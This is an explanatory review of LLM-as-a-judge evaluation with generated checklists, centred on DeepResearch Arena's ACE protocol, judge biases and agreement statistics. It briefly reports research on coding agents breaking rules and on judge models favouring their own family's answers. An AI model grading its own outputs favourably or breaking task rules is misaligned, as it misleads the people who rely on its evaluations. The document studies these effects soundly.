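# Grading open-ended research answers with generated checklists and LLM judges

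## Why research answers without a reference answer are hard to grade

Language models now survey literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, and the people who build and use them need to know how good that work is. An arithmetic problem is simple to grade because it has a reference answer, which is an answer accepted in advance as correct that graders can compare others with. Most research tasks have no reference answer. One response is to have a language model write a checklist of criteria for a particular task, then have a language model grade the answer against each item. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), which presents a software library for this method, notes that developers use such checklists to compare models and to train them.

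*DeepResearch Arena* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research tasks drawn from academic seminars, gives as an example the task of designing a double-blind protocol to test whether a supplement works. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the people who measure the results know who received the supplement. A competent reviewer might accept either of two designs. One would split 200 volunteers at random between supplement and placebo and compare the groups after twelve weeks. The other, a crossover design, would give every volunteer both, in random order, with a break in between. The crossover design needs fewer people, but its results are unreliable if the supplement's effect outlasts the break.

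Exact match gives credit only to an answer identical to the reference, so it would fail both the two-group trial and the crossover design against any reference but their own. Measures of text overlap are less strict. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference. If the reference were the two-group trial, the crossover design would score badly because it is worded differently. But a copy of the reference with one sentence changed, so that the people measuring the results know who took the placebo, would keep nearly all its overlap even though the trial would no longer be double-blind. Overlap is a poor guide even where references exist. For news summaries, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter et al., 2023) found that three versions of ROUGE had average rank correlations with human ratings of only 0.165 to 0.205, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

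The remaining option is to compare the answer's meaning with that of a reference, which works well when there is one correct answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade mathematics answers, and it accepted wrong ones in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. For the supplement trial, the same procedure would mark down the crossover design because it differs from the two-group design in the reference, so the grade would measure closeness to one of many possible solutions.

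The task still has objective criteria. Any sound protocol needs random assignment, a placebo that participants cannot tell from the supplement, and a justification for the number of volunteers. A grader can check for these without a reference answer, if the grader knows to look for them.

### Human graders, overall scores and fixed rubrics

The usual standard is grading by a person who knows the field. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but also exceptionally slow and costly, and Wan and colleagues add that human graders are subjective and disagree with one another. Long answers are even harder to grade. Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HelloBench*, a benchmark of long texts, that people struggle to sum up a long text in a single grade.

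An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's answer. In the simplest setup, it reads the task and the answer and returns an overall score, such as 7 out of 10, without using a checklist. Zheng and colleagues warned that these scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. They also described pairwise comparison, where the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. This method is more stable, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Wan and colleagues argue that judges, especially smaller models, have trouble understanding complex tasks and analysing answers in detail.

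A fixed rubric is one set of criteria applied unchanged to every task. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a typical one, with marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A fixed rubric at least shows where an answer lost its marks. Its weakness is generality. "Completeness" gives a judge no hint that a crossover trial needs a break between treatments, so the judge has to fill in the requirements of the task for itself, perhaps differently each time. People can write criteria by hand for each task instead, but Wan and colleagues object that this is hard to scale. (Terminology varies, and many papers call a task-specific checklist a rubric too.)

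Wan and colleagues make these complaints in a passage recommending their own method, and they give no measurements there to support them. Many experiments, however, have documented the biases of LLM judges.

### What sways an LLM judge

A bias, in this literature, is a systematic shift in a judge's grades caused by something that should not matter.

Position bias occurs when a judge comparing answers prefers one because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. The effect has almost disappeared in recent judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how many more verdicts per hundred change when the answers are swapped than when the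 same prompt is sent twice. The differences were 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026. However, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts in a panel of four older open-weight model families, more than random choice would produce.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, originally meant that judges preferred longer answers even when they were no better. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by putting a rephrased copy of a list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The direction of the bias now depends on the model. On a scale from −1 (always the shorter answer) to +1 (always the longer), Soumik measured +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 on pairs that deserved a tie. Lukassen and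 colleagues found that all five 2026 judges in their study too often stopped preferring a better answer once it was padded. Some of this could be fair grading, since padding may also make an answer less clear.

Self-preference is a judge model's preference for text from itself or its own model family. It is hard to measure because a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues addressed this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. In all four model families, answers won more often with a judge from the same family than with other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A naive comparison on the same data had put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, but the corrected figure is 7.6 for both. Text from the same family is also easier for the judge model to predict, and controlling for this reduces the effect by 61%, though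 this is an association and does not establish the cause.

Presentation also affects judges' choices. Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type). Formatting swayed all five judges, though GPT-4o only slightly. It affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 far more than length or position did. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 still react to emotional tone and to citations. The citations in their study were invented, so a judge may be right to mark an answer down for including one. The recent experiments all used pairwise comparison, so the effects may differ in size when a judge grades a single answer.

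Wan and colleagues describe judges taking "heuristic shortcuts" but do not define the phrase. They probably mean grading by fluency, format or confidence instead of substance. For example, a protocol for a supplement trial could earn a high overall score for its tidy headings, assured tone and precise-looking sample size, even if the person handing out the capsules knows which ones are placebos.

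### From fixed criteria to a checklist for each task

The two-stage protocol is meant to prevent that shortcut. First a generator, which can be a model or a person, reads the task and writes a checklist, giving each item a weight. For the supplement trial, one item might be whether anyone in contact with the participants can tell the capsules apart, and another whether the protocol justifies its sample size. An LLM judge then reads the answer and gives each item a yes or no, a three-level mark, or a rating. The score is the weighted average of these verdicts. Wan and colleagues grade the open-ended part of DeepResearch Arena this way. A polished protocol that reveals which capsules are placebos should now lose the marks for blinding, provided the generator included an item on blinding and the judge applies it as written.

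The idea grew out of attempts to give judges better instructions. In G-Eval, Liu and colleagues kept the criteria fixed, such as the coherence of a summary on a scale from 1 to 5, but had the judge model write its own evaluation steps before scoring. One step might be to find the article's main topic, and another to check that the summary covers it. To avoid many identical whole-number scores, the method averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model would give it. With GPT-4, the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.514, far above that of ROUGE. The model-written steps contributed little, since the correlation was still 0.500 without them.

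In 2024 models began to write the criteria too. As Zhou and Tan describe it, TICK, a method from Cook and colleagues, uses a single prompt to turn a task into yes/no questions, and the score is the share that the judge answers with yes. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,024 requests from real chatbot users, used GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to generate 5 to 10 questions per request, which the researchers reviewed by hand. For an essay on the G20 summit, one question was whether the essay ran to more than 1,200 words, as the user had requested. The WildBench judge used the checklist only as guidance and returned one score from 1 to 10, so nobody could tell how much any item had counted. HelloBench, also from 2024, had its judge answer each item and combined the answers with weights fitted to human scores, but the researchers designed the items once for each kind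 of task rather than for each task. DeepResearch Arena's protocol combined these features, with model-written items for each task and a separate weight and verdict for each item.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Whether a checklist helps depends mostly on how closely the resulting grades match those of other graders, usually people. Papers report this agreement using a few statistics that are easy to misread.

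**Spearman's and Kendall's correlations** compare rankings. Suppose people rank five protocols 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks the same five 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between the two ranks of each protocol:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Four protocols are one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's τ is based on pairs. Five protocols make ten pairs; the judge orders eight of them as people do and reverses two, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because the same rankings give different values of ρ and τ, one should not compare a ρ from one paper with a τ from another. G-Eval's 0.514 is a ρ, and the τ for the same ratings is 0.418. Neither statistic measures how high the grades are, so a judge that gives every protocol two points too many still gets a perfect 1.

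Correlations with human judgments also depend on whether researchers compare whole models or single answers. Lin and colleagues report a Pearson correlation (calculated from the scores themselves) of 0.95 between WildBench's 1-to-10 scores and a ranking based on human votes. They used each model's average score over 1,024 tasks, so errors on single answers largely cancel out. G-Eval's correlation of 0.514 is for individual summaries, which is a much harder test.

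**Cohen's kappa** is for two graders who sort things into categories, such as yes and no. It corrects for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. If a person and a judge each say yes in 10 of 20 verdicts, and they agree on eight yeses and eight noes, then Pₒ is 0.8, Pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.6.

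**Krippendorff's alpha** is a similar measure that works for any number of graders. It is defined as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For example, suppose three judges grade four items. They all say yes on two items, all say no on one, and split two to one in favour of yes on the last. Each item gives three pairs of verdicts, and two of the twelve pairs disagree, so Dₒ is 0.167. There are eight yes verdicts and four no verdicts in total, so two drawn at random differ with probability 0.485, which is Dₑ. α is therefore about 0.66.

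**Macro F1** treats the human verdicts as correct. The F1 for "no" is twice the number of items that both the judge and the human marked "no", divided by the total number of "no" verdicts they gave. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. In the 20-verdict example, both F1 scores are 16/20, so macro F1 is 0.8.

The statistics diverge when most verdicts are "yes", which happens whenever strong answers are graded against an easy checklist. The first row below repeats the 20-verdict example. In the other two rows, the human says yes 18 times and no twice.

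| Judge's verdicts | Raw agreement | κ | α | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten yes, ten no; four errors | 80% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Two noes, both on the wrong items | 80% | −0.11 | −0.08 | 0.44 |
| Yes to everything | 90% | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.47 |

With such extreme data, the judge with the highest raw agreement could have graded without reading the answers. Published agreement percentages can also mislead when the data are less extreme. Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time did much to make LLM judges respectable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' paper, and found raw agreement 33.8 to 41.3 points above kappa. An agreement of 85% there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the average gap was only 10.2 points.

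Researchers disagree about what to do with a low kappa on lopsided data. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.85 for one judge on one kind of violation and values just below zero on two others, and attributes the low values mainly to the rarity of those violations. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement and two substitutes for kappa, including PABAK. But for yes/no verdicts PABAK is just twice the raw agreement minus one, so it is 0.6 in both of the first two rows of the table, although the second judge caught neither failure. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using agreement statistics to choose a judge when the truth is known, and recommends the average of the judge's success rates on each kind of verdict. That average is 0.80 for the first row and 0.44 for the second.

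That seems the better approach for checklists, where the failed items carry most of the information. It doesn't solve the problem of small numbers, though. If the judge in the second row had put one of its two noes on the right item, its kappa would have risen from −0.11 to 0.44. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, pairwise kappa and raw agreement together, which is the cautious choice, but a reader would also want to know how many noes there were.

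## The two-stage protocol from start to finish

Wan and colleagues released their version of the protocol, Adaptively-generated Checklist Evaluation (ACE), in September 2025 as part of DeepResearch Arena. The extended version of their paper includes both prompts, one complete checklist and one graded answer, so a reader can follow a grade from the task to the final score.

The tasks come from recordings of more than 200 academic seminars in 12 disciplines. Claude Sonnet 4 picked research ideas from the transcripts and turned them into tasks of at most 100 words, each with a concrete deliverable. Each task belongs to one of three phases: Synthesize (surveying what is known), Design (planning a study, a system or a measure) and Evaluate (testing or comparing). The supplement trial is a Design task.

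This produced more than 10,000 tasks. To save money, the researchers graded systems on only 100 of them, the top scorers in a tournament where GPT-4o mini compared tasks in pairs. They give two rounds as an example setting. About a quarter of the tasks would still be unbeaten after two rounds, so the final 100 would depend a good deal on how the tasks happened to be paired and on the confidence figure the model attached to each choice. Whatever the number of rounds, these are the tasks that one model ranked highest, and they may not be typical of the rest.

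### Writing the checklist

In the first stage, the generator reads the task and writes three to six items. Each item has a title, a description of what to look for and a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights should add up to about 1. The researchers tell the generator to give the largest weight to whatever the task most depends on, to vary the weights from task to task and not to use generic titles. The generator does not see a reference answer or any of the answers the judge will grade.

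The prompt also sets priorities for ten types of task:

| Phase | Type of task | What the checklist should emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesize | Literature survey | Comprehensiveness, source quality |
| Synthesize | Trend or market scan | Data accuracy, insight into trends |
| Synthesize | Requirements analysis | Coverage of stakeholders, validation of needs |
| Design | Hypothesis generation | Testability, theoretical grounding |
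| Design | Method or experiment plan | Methodological rigour, feasibility |
| Design | Prototype or system specification | Technical accuracy, completeness |
| Design | Evaluation metric design | Validity, applicability |
| Evaluate | Empirical or simulation test | Statistical rigour, interpretation of results |
| Evaluate | Replicability review | Clarity about methods, detection of bias |
| Evaluate | Comparative analysis | Fairness, analytical depth |

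These priorities make ACE less adaptive than its name suggests. Every experiment plan, whether for a food supplement or a sorting algorithm, starts from rigour and feasibility, and the model fills in the details. The sample output in the prompt may also steer the generator. It has four items weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the only checklist in the paper has four items weighted 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. One checklist is too little evidence to conclude that the generator copied the sample.

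The generator also works from memory, whereas some other protocols let it search the web first. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a model without search tools writes items that an outdated answer can satisfy. They tested RACE, a related method in which a model also writes weighted criteria, on 20 fast-changing topics such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. RACE gave nearly the same average comprehensiveness score to up-to-date reports (50.02) and to reports whose information stopped eleven months earlier (50.04). Ben Avraham and colleagues were promoting a rival method and did not run this test on ACE, but ACE's generator has the same limitation. It could seriously weaken the grading of a literature survey, though it would do little harm to the supplement trial because the principles of blinding change slowly.

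### Scoring one item at a time

ACE uses separate scoring, with one judge call per item. The judge receives the task, the whole answer and a single item, then returns a whole number from 0 to 10 and a short justification. It doesn't receive the other items or the item's weight. If all eight systems in the study answered all 100 tasks, a full run took 2,400 to 4,800 judge calls.

The extra calls probably reduce what psychologists call the halo effect. When a judge grades several qualities at once, its general impression tends to influence every grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark 2,377 student essays, and found in a follow-up test that grading each quality in its own call halved the effect.

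ACE's instructions to the judge are strict. The researchers tell it to act as an academic known for exacting standards, to "assume inadequacy by default" and to consider whether a specialist would approve the work for publication. A rating of 8 to 10 requires flawless treatment of every nuance. Ratings of 5 to 7 are for functional work with significant limits, 1 to 4 for work with deep deficiencies, and 0 for an answer that does not address the item at all. This scale has no obvious place for a protocol that is sound and complete but unremarkable, as many good research plans are.

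How much such wording changes the grades seems to depend on the judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs and found a leniency rate of 81.3% with a basic prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one, although accuracy was similar. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that a "strict" persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9% when the model could reason at length. No persona had much effect on the best judges in that study. Wan and colleagues did not try ACE with a milder prompt, so its low scores could come from poor answers, a severe judge or both.

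The final score is the weighted average of the ratings:

ACE = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here r is an item's rating and w is its weight. When the weights add up to 1, the division changes nothing.

### The hypergraph example

The paper's example is a Design task from a computer science seminar. A hypergraph is a network in which one link, called a hyperedge, can join any number of points. In edge-colored clustering, every hyperedge has a colour that stands for a category, and the aim is to give each point one colour so that as few hyperedges as possible contain a point of a different colour from their own. One fast algorithm is proven to make at most twice as many mistakes as the best possible solution. The task is to design an experiment comparing that algorithm with other fast methods. The plan must cover datasets, significance tests and a check that running time grows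 in proportion to the total size of the hyperedges.

For this task Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a checklist of four items. The researchers report that one answer received 4.35 from ACE and 4.5 out of 10 from human graders, but they do not give the ratings for the separate items. The ratings below are illustrative, chosen because they produce the right total:

| Item | Weight | Illustrative rating | Contribution |
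|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological rigour and experimental design | 0.45 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Technical accuracy and theoretical grounding | 0.30 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Completeness and feasibility | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Clarity and documentation | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 4.35 |

Ratings of 3, 7, 4 and 3 would also give 4.35, but for a very different answer, one with accurate theory and a poor experiment. Readers need the item ratings to see what went wrong.

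The titles resemble those of the fixed rubric that Soumik used for every task, which also included accuracy, completeness and clarity. The descriptions are more specific, since they name the algorithm and the running time to be checked, but each combines several requirements. The first item covers controls, a fair comparison, experimental conditions, a clear hypothesis and the check on running time, and the judge has to give a single score for all of them. Some requirements also appear twice. For example, significance testing comes under both technical accuracy and completeness, so an answer that leaves it out can lose marks on items worth 0.45 of the total.

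The four checklist items also don't require an estimate of the optimum, which an experiment needs to test the algorithm's guarantee. The guarantee concerns the distance from the best possible solution, which is hard to compute for a large hypergraph. The estimate could be a lower bound on the number of mistakes that any solution must make. A judge that knows the field might still mark an answer down under technical accuracy for omitting the estimate, but another judge might not.

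The same thing could easily happen with the supplement trial. With three to six items per checklist, blinding would probably share an item with random assignment and sample size. Suppose that item has a weight of 0.45 and its rating falls from 7 to 4 because the protocol reveals which capsules are placebos. The total would fall by 1.35 points, but a reader couldn't tell from the score that blinding was the problem, as they could from a separate yes-or-no item on blinding.

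### Results for eight systems

Wan and colleagues graded eight systems from 2025, all with access to web search. The table gives their average ACE scores and the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that each system used, in thousands:

| System | ACE, English | ACE, Chinese | Tokens, English | Tokens, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-deepresearch | 4.03 | 3.88 | 5.59 | 12.5 |
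| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.81 | 3.58 | 64.09 | 19.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.97 | 4.03 | 4.29 | 9.14 |
| Grok 4 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 3.16 | 6.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.43 | 2.22 | 1.20 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 2.41 | 2.00 | 1.21 | 2.85 |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 2.23 | 2.05 | 1.07 | 2.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.21 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 2.02 |

Scores run from 2.21 to 4.03 in English and from 1.87 to 4.03 in Chinese. No system averaged 5, the score that the judge's instructions assign to basic competence. Wan and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is a substantial challenge for the best agents of the time. They may be right, but they did not have ACE grade any expert-written answers, so nobody knows what a good researcher would score.

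The paper also gives no margins of error and does not say how the 100 tasks divide between English and Chinese. The 0.02 gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o search preview is too small to mean anything. The gap between o4-mini-deepresearch and the four GPT-4 systems, about 1.6 points or more in both languages, is much harder to attribute to noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro trails the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.84 in English but leads it by 0.45 in Chinese, and the paper does not explain why.

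Across the eight systems, those that used more tokens generally scored higher, with a Spearman correlation between tokens and ACE scores of 0.92 in English and 0.83 in Chinese. This does not prove a length bias, because a system that does more research will often write a fuller and better report. Gemini 2.5 Flash also used eleven times as many tokens per English task as o4-mini-deepresearch and still scored lower, so length alone did not decide the ranking. Separating the effect of length from that of quality would have required padding or shortening the same answers and grading them again.

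The benchmark pairs ACE with a factual measure called Keypoint-Aligned Evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts the key points from the web pages that a report cites, then counts how many of them the report supports, contradicts or leaves out. Because the points come from the report's own sources, a report that repeats a bad source scores well on this measure. The two measures can diverge widely. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini search preview both supported 78.7% of their key points, but their ACE scores were 3.81 and 2.23.

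The Chinese results for this measure may rest on very little data. GPT-4.1 mini's figures of 76.5%, 5.9% and 17.6% match 13, 1 and 3 points out of 17, and the other seven systems' figures fit totals between 18 and 58 points. The paper does not report the counts.

### The human check

To see whether ACE agrees with people, the researchers had three annotators independently rate each answer in a random sample of tasks, then compared the average human rating with the ACE score. The Spearman correlation was 0.81, the Pearson correlation 0.76 and Kendall's τ 0.65. The correlations for the factual measure were slightly higher, at 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68.

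These are high correlations, but the researchers do not give the sample size. If the sample contained 20 answers, the usual 95% interval around a Pearson correlation of 0.76 would run from 0.48 to 0.90. With 100 answers, it would run from 0.66 to 0.83. They also do not report how well the three annotators agreed, or whether they calculated the correlations within each task or across all answers together. The systems differ so much that, if all answers were pooled, a judge could reach a fairly high correlation just by telling a long research report from a short search summary.

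A correlation also cannot show whether a judge is too harsh. In Sunkavalli's main set of essays, all 12 judges' marks correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest judge's average mark was 219 points below the most lenient judge's on a 1,000-point scale. The hypergraph answer's two scores were only 0.15 apart, which is mildly reassuring, but the researchers chose that answer to illustrate strong agreement.

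The annotators also worked from the same criteria as the judge. Their ratings therefore test whether Gemini 2.5 Flash applies a checklist roughly as people do, which it seems to, but not whether the checklist contains the right items. If the hypergraph checklist omits the distance from the optimum, annotators who follow it will probably ignore that distance too, and agreement will stay high. Testing the criteria would require experts to grade the answers without having seen the checklist.

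### Does separating the two stages reduce bias?

Wan and colleagues claim that separating the writing of the checklist from the scoring reduces bias, especially bias from a judge's limited comprehension or from shortcuts. They describe a high-capacity model such as GPT-4o writing the checklist and "a separate LLM" scoring the answers, but in their experiments Gemini 2.5 Flash did both. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept both the claim and the single model in *Deep Research Arena*, the conference version of the paper, published in March 2026. They say they used one model for consistency across the stages of evaluation, though they had used several to create the tasks, arguing that diversity reduces bias.

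Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search, was also one of the eight systems under test, so it wrote the checklists, answered the questions and graded its own answers along with the others. It ranked second in English and third in Chinese. This doesn't prove that it favoured its own answers, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference can persist when models grade against written criteria. If the checklists favoured points that Gemini would include in its own answers, the human check would not catch this, because the annotators used the same checklists. A simple test would have been to have a model from another company write new checklists and grade the same answers.

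ACE still separates the two steps in time. The generator writes the criteria before it sees any answer, so it cannot fit them to one. If the researchers froze each task's checklist and applied it unchanged to every answer, all eight systems were also graded on the same criteria. A judge with a fixed list has less freedom to discount a criterion, such as blinding, because a report is otherwise impressive. These are sensible reasons to expect less bias, but the paper contains no experiment that tests this.

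*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides some support for dividing the work. A strong model extracted the official answers and marking criteria for 24 Taiwanese exam questions, and cheaper models then did the grading. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. However, the judges' reliability depended mainly on the official answers. On a subset of 12 questions, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full guidance, 0.888 with the official answer alone and 0.628 with neither.

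ACE gives its judge criteria but no official answer. This experiment did not isolate that combination, though three of the essay questions used it. On the essays, the judges scored six AI writers within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Without human graders, there is no way to know whether the essays were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart.

Separating the two stages may also move a bias from the judge into the checklist. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had three Claude models grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. With a hand-written checklist, 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports passed, depending on the judge, but only 0% to 4.2% passed with a model-written one. Nearly all the model-written items that correct reports failed required something that wasn't part of the task, such as advice on how to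 fix the weakness. Changing the judge made little difference because each judge applied the checklist it was given.

ACE would reduce this effect, because an unwanted item lowers the score by at most its share of the weight, whereas in the cloud study a single failed item failed the whole report. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one failed item per report, the pass rate for correct reports under another model-written checklist rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. But an averaged score still includes the unwanted item, and a judge told to grade only on that item cannot exclude it.

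Wan and colleagues call ACE a "more reliable alternative" to existing methods, but they did not grade the same answers with an overall score or a fixed rubric, so the correlation of 0.81 with human ratings has no baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash might have come close to it without a checklist, by giving each answer a mark out of 10, since G-Eval did almost as well without its model-written steps.

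## How a checklist is generated for a task

ACE generates a checklist from the task alone. Other methods also give the generator sample answers, users' complaints, published sources or the answer being graded. These inputs can suggest criteria the generator would have missed, but they can also lead it to turn someone's preferences, or one solution's arbitrary choices, into requirements.

Zhou and Tan sort the methods in their AutoChecklist library into five strategies:

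| Strategy | Where the items come from | One list covers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task, sometimes with a reference answer | One task |
| Contrastive | Differences between better and worse answers | One task |
| Inductive | Many comments or reviews | A whole dataset |
| Deductive | General qualities that experts have defined | A whole dataset |
| Interactive | People and models thinking aloud as they evaluate | A whole dataset |

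Only direct and contrastive generation produce a separate checklist for each task. A checklist written for a whole dataset is a fixed rubric, although it can be far more detailed than "accuracy, completeness, clarity".

### Direct generation

TICK is the simplest case. Its prompt contains several examples and asks for two to eight items (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025, *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*). Everything on the list comes from the wording of the task and what the generator already knows. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) warns that such a list may only restate the task piece by piece. For the supplement trial, the list would surely include whether the trial is double-blind, because those words are in the task, but it might not include whether the capsules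 taste the same.

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps. Their baseline asked for yes/no questions about essential requirements, in specific wording taken from the task. One variant told the generator to consider possible answers, which leads to items such as whether a response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres. A second halved the list's length, a third increased it by half, and a fourth had the generator rate its own list and rewrite it. The fifth used TICK's prompt without the examples, which the TICK paper had not specified. GPT-4o wrote 22,985 items, and eight judge models used them to compare pairs of answers or to rate single ones.

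No variant was best in every case. Anticipating answers worked well when GPT-4o was the judge, but several smaller judges did better with TICK's prompt or with the rewritten lists. Furuhashi and colleagues conclude that the method should suit the judge and the task. That advice is hard to follow in a benchmark, which needs one checklist that any judge can apply.

In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o the conversation so far, the user's request and a reference response, and have it write 5 to 10 yes/no questions so that a small, cheap model can do the judging. Such a model may not be able to work out the date of the fifteenth day after Christmas, but it can check whether an answer contains "Jan 9 2025". They therefore prompt GPT-4o to include the necessary keywords, formats, counts and values in the questions.

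The same instruction could do harm in an open research task. If the reference were the two-group supplement trial, an obvious item would be whether the protocol divides 200 volunteers into two groups, and the crossover design would fail it. Wei and colleagues consider reference answers of limited use for open-ended requests, and their prompt requires questions that suit all possible responses. Only that requirement guards against items that would wrongly fail the crossover design. RocketEval isn't unusual in showing the generator a reference, since three of AutoChecklist's seven ready-made methods for single tasks do so.

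### Learning from better and worse answers

Contrastive generation bases a checklist on the ways answers actually fail. To make checklists for training models, Viswanathan and colleagues had four small Qwen2.5 models of different sizes answer each instruction. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then read the answers and wrote a checklist of all their possible failings, rating each item's importance from 0 to 100. If a small model's supplement protocol did not explain what happens when volunteers drop out, that omission could become an item.

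The researchers compared these lists with directly generated ones. They judged 50 pairs by hand and had GPT-4o judge 500. An "atomic" item tests only one thing, and a "natural" item follows from the instruction.

| Quality | Direct: by hand | Direct: GPT-4o | Contrastive: by hand | Contrastive: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.0 | 98.6 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 | 64.8 |
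| Objective | 88.5 | 88.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| Natural | 94.9 | 88.0 | 93.9 | 85.1 |
| Share of lists preferred (%) | 38.0 | 40.6 | 56.0 | 51.2 |

Viswanathan and colleagues describe the trends as consistent between the evaluation by hand and the one by GPT-4o, but the two disagree on which lists are more comprehensive. Overall, the contrastive lists won 28 to 19 in the evaluation by hand, a gap that chance could easily produce. Their 256 to 203 lead in GPT-4o's evaluation is less likely to be due to chance, and models trained on them also improved more.

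People scored the direct lists 68.0 for atomic items, while GPT-4o scored them 98.6. Part of this gap may come from the different samples, since the 50 instructions were from an easier subset, but the gap suggests that a model may not notice when an item combines several requirements. That would be a problem for any method that relies on a model to clean up its own list.

Comparing sample answers also misses any mistake that every small model makes. And if the better answers are also longer or tidier, the generator may write items that reward length or tidiness. In Zhou and Tan's test on 100 pairs of answers, the contrastive method gave the preferred answer a higher score 70 times and TICK did so 75 times. The difference is too small to favour TICK, but the result does not support the contrastive method either.

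### Writing items from the answer under evaluation

CE-Judge, a multilingual grading method introduced in *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2025), shows the checklist generator the answer that the judge will grade. For reasoning questions, the model first reduces the task and the answer separately to one to four general concepts each. It then writes two lists. One list, of up to three items, comes from the full answer and the task's concepts, and covers criteria that the answer suggests but the task does not specify. The other, of up to six items, comes from the full task and the answer's concepts. Finally, the judge receives both lists, responds to the items it finds most useful, and gives an overall score or picks the better of two answers.

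Generating the checklist from the answer as well as the task can make its items more specific. For example, a crossover trial needs a break between treatments, but that requirement is meaningless for a two-group trial, so the generator can write a better item if it has the protocol's design. But using the answer can also bias the checklist towards the answer's strengths. If a protocol has a page on dosage and nothing on dropouts, the generator is more likely to write items about dosage. Two competing protocols also get different checklists, so the difference between their grades partly reflects the difference between the checklists.

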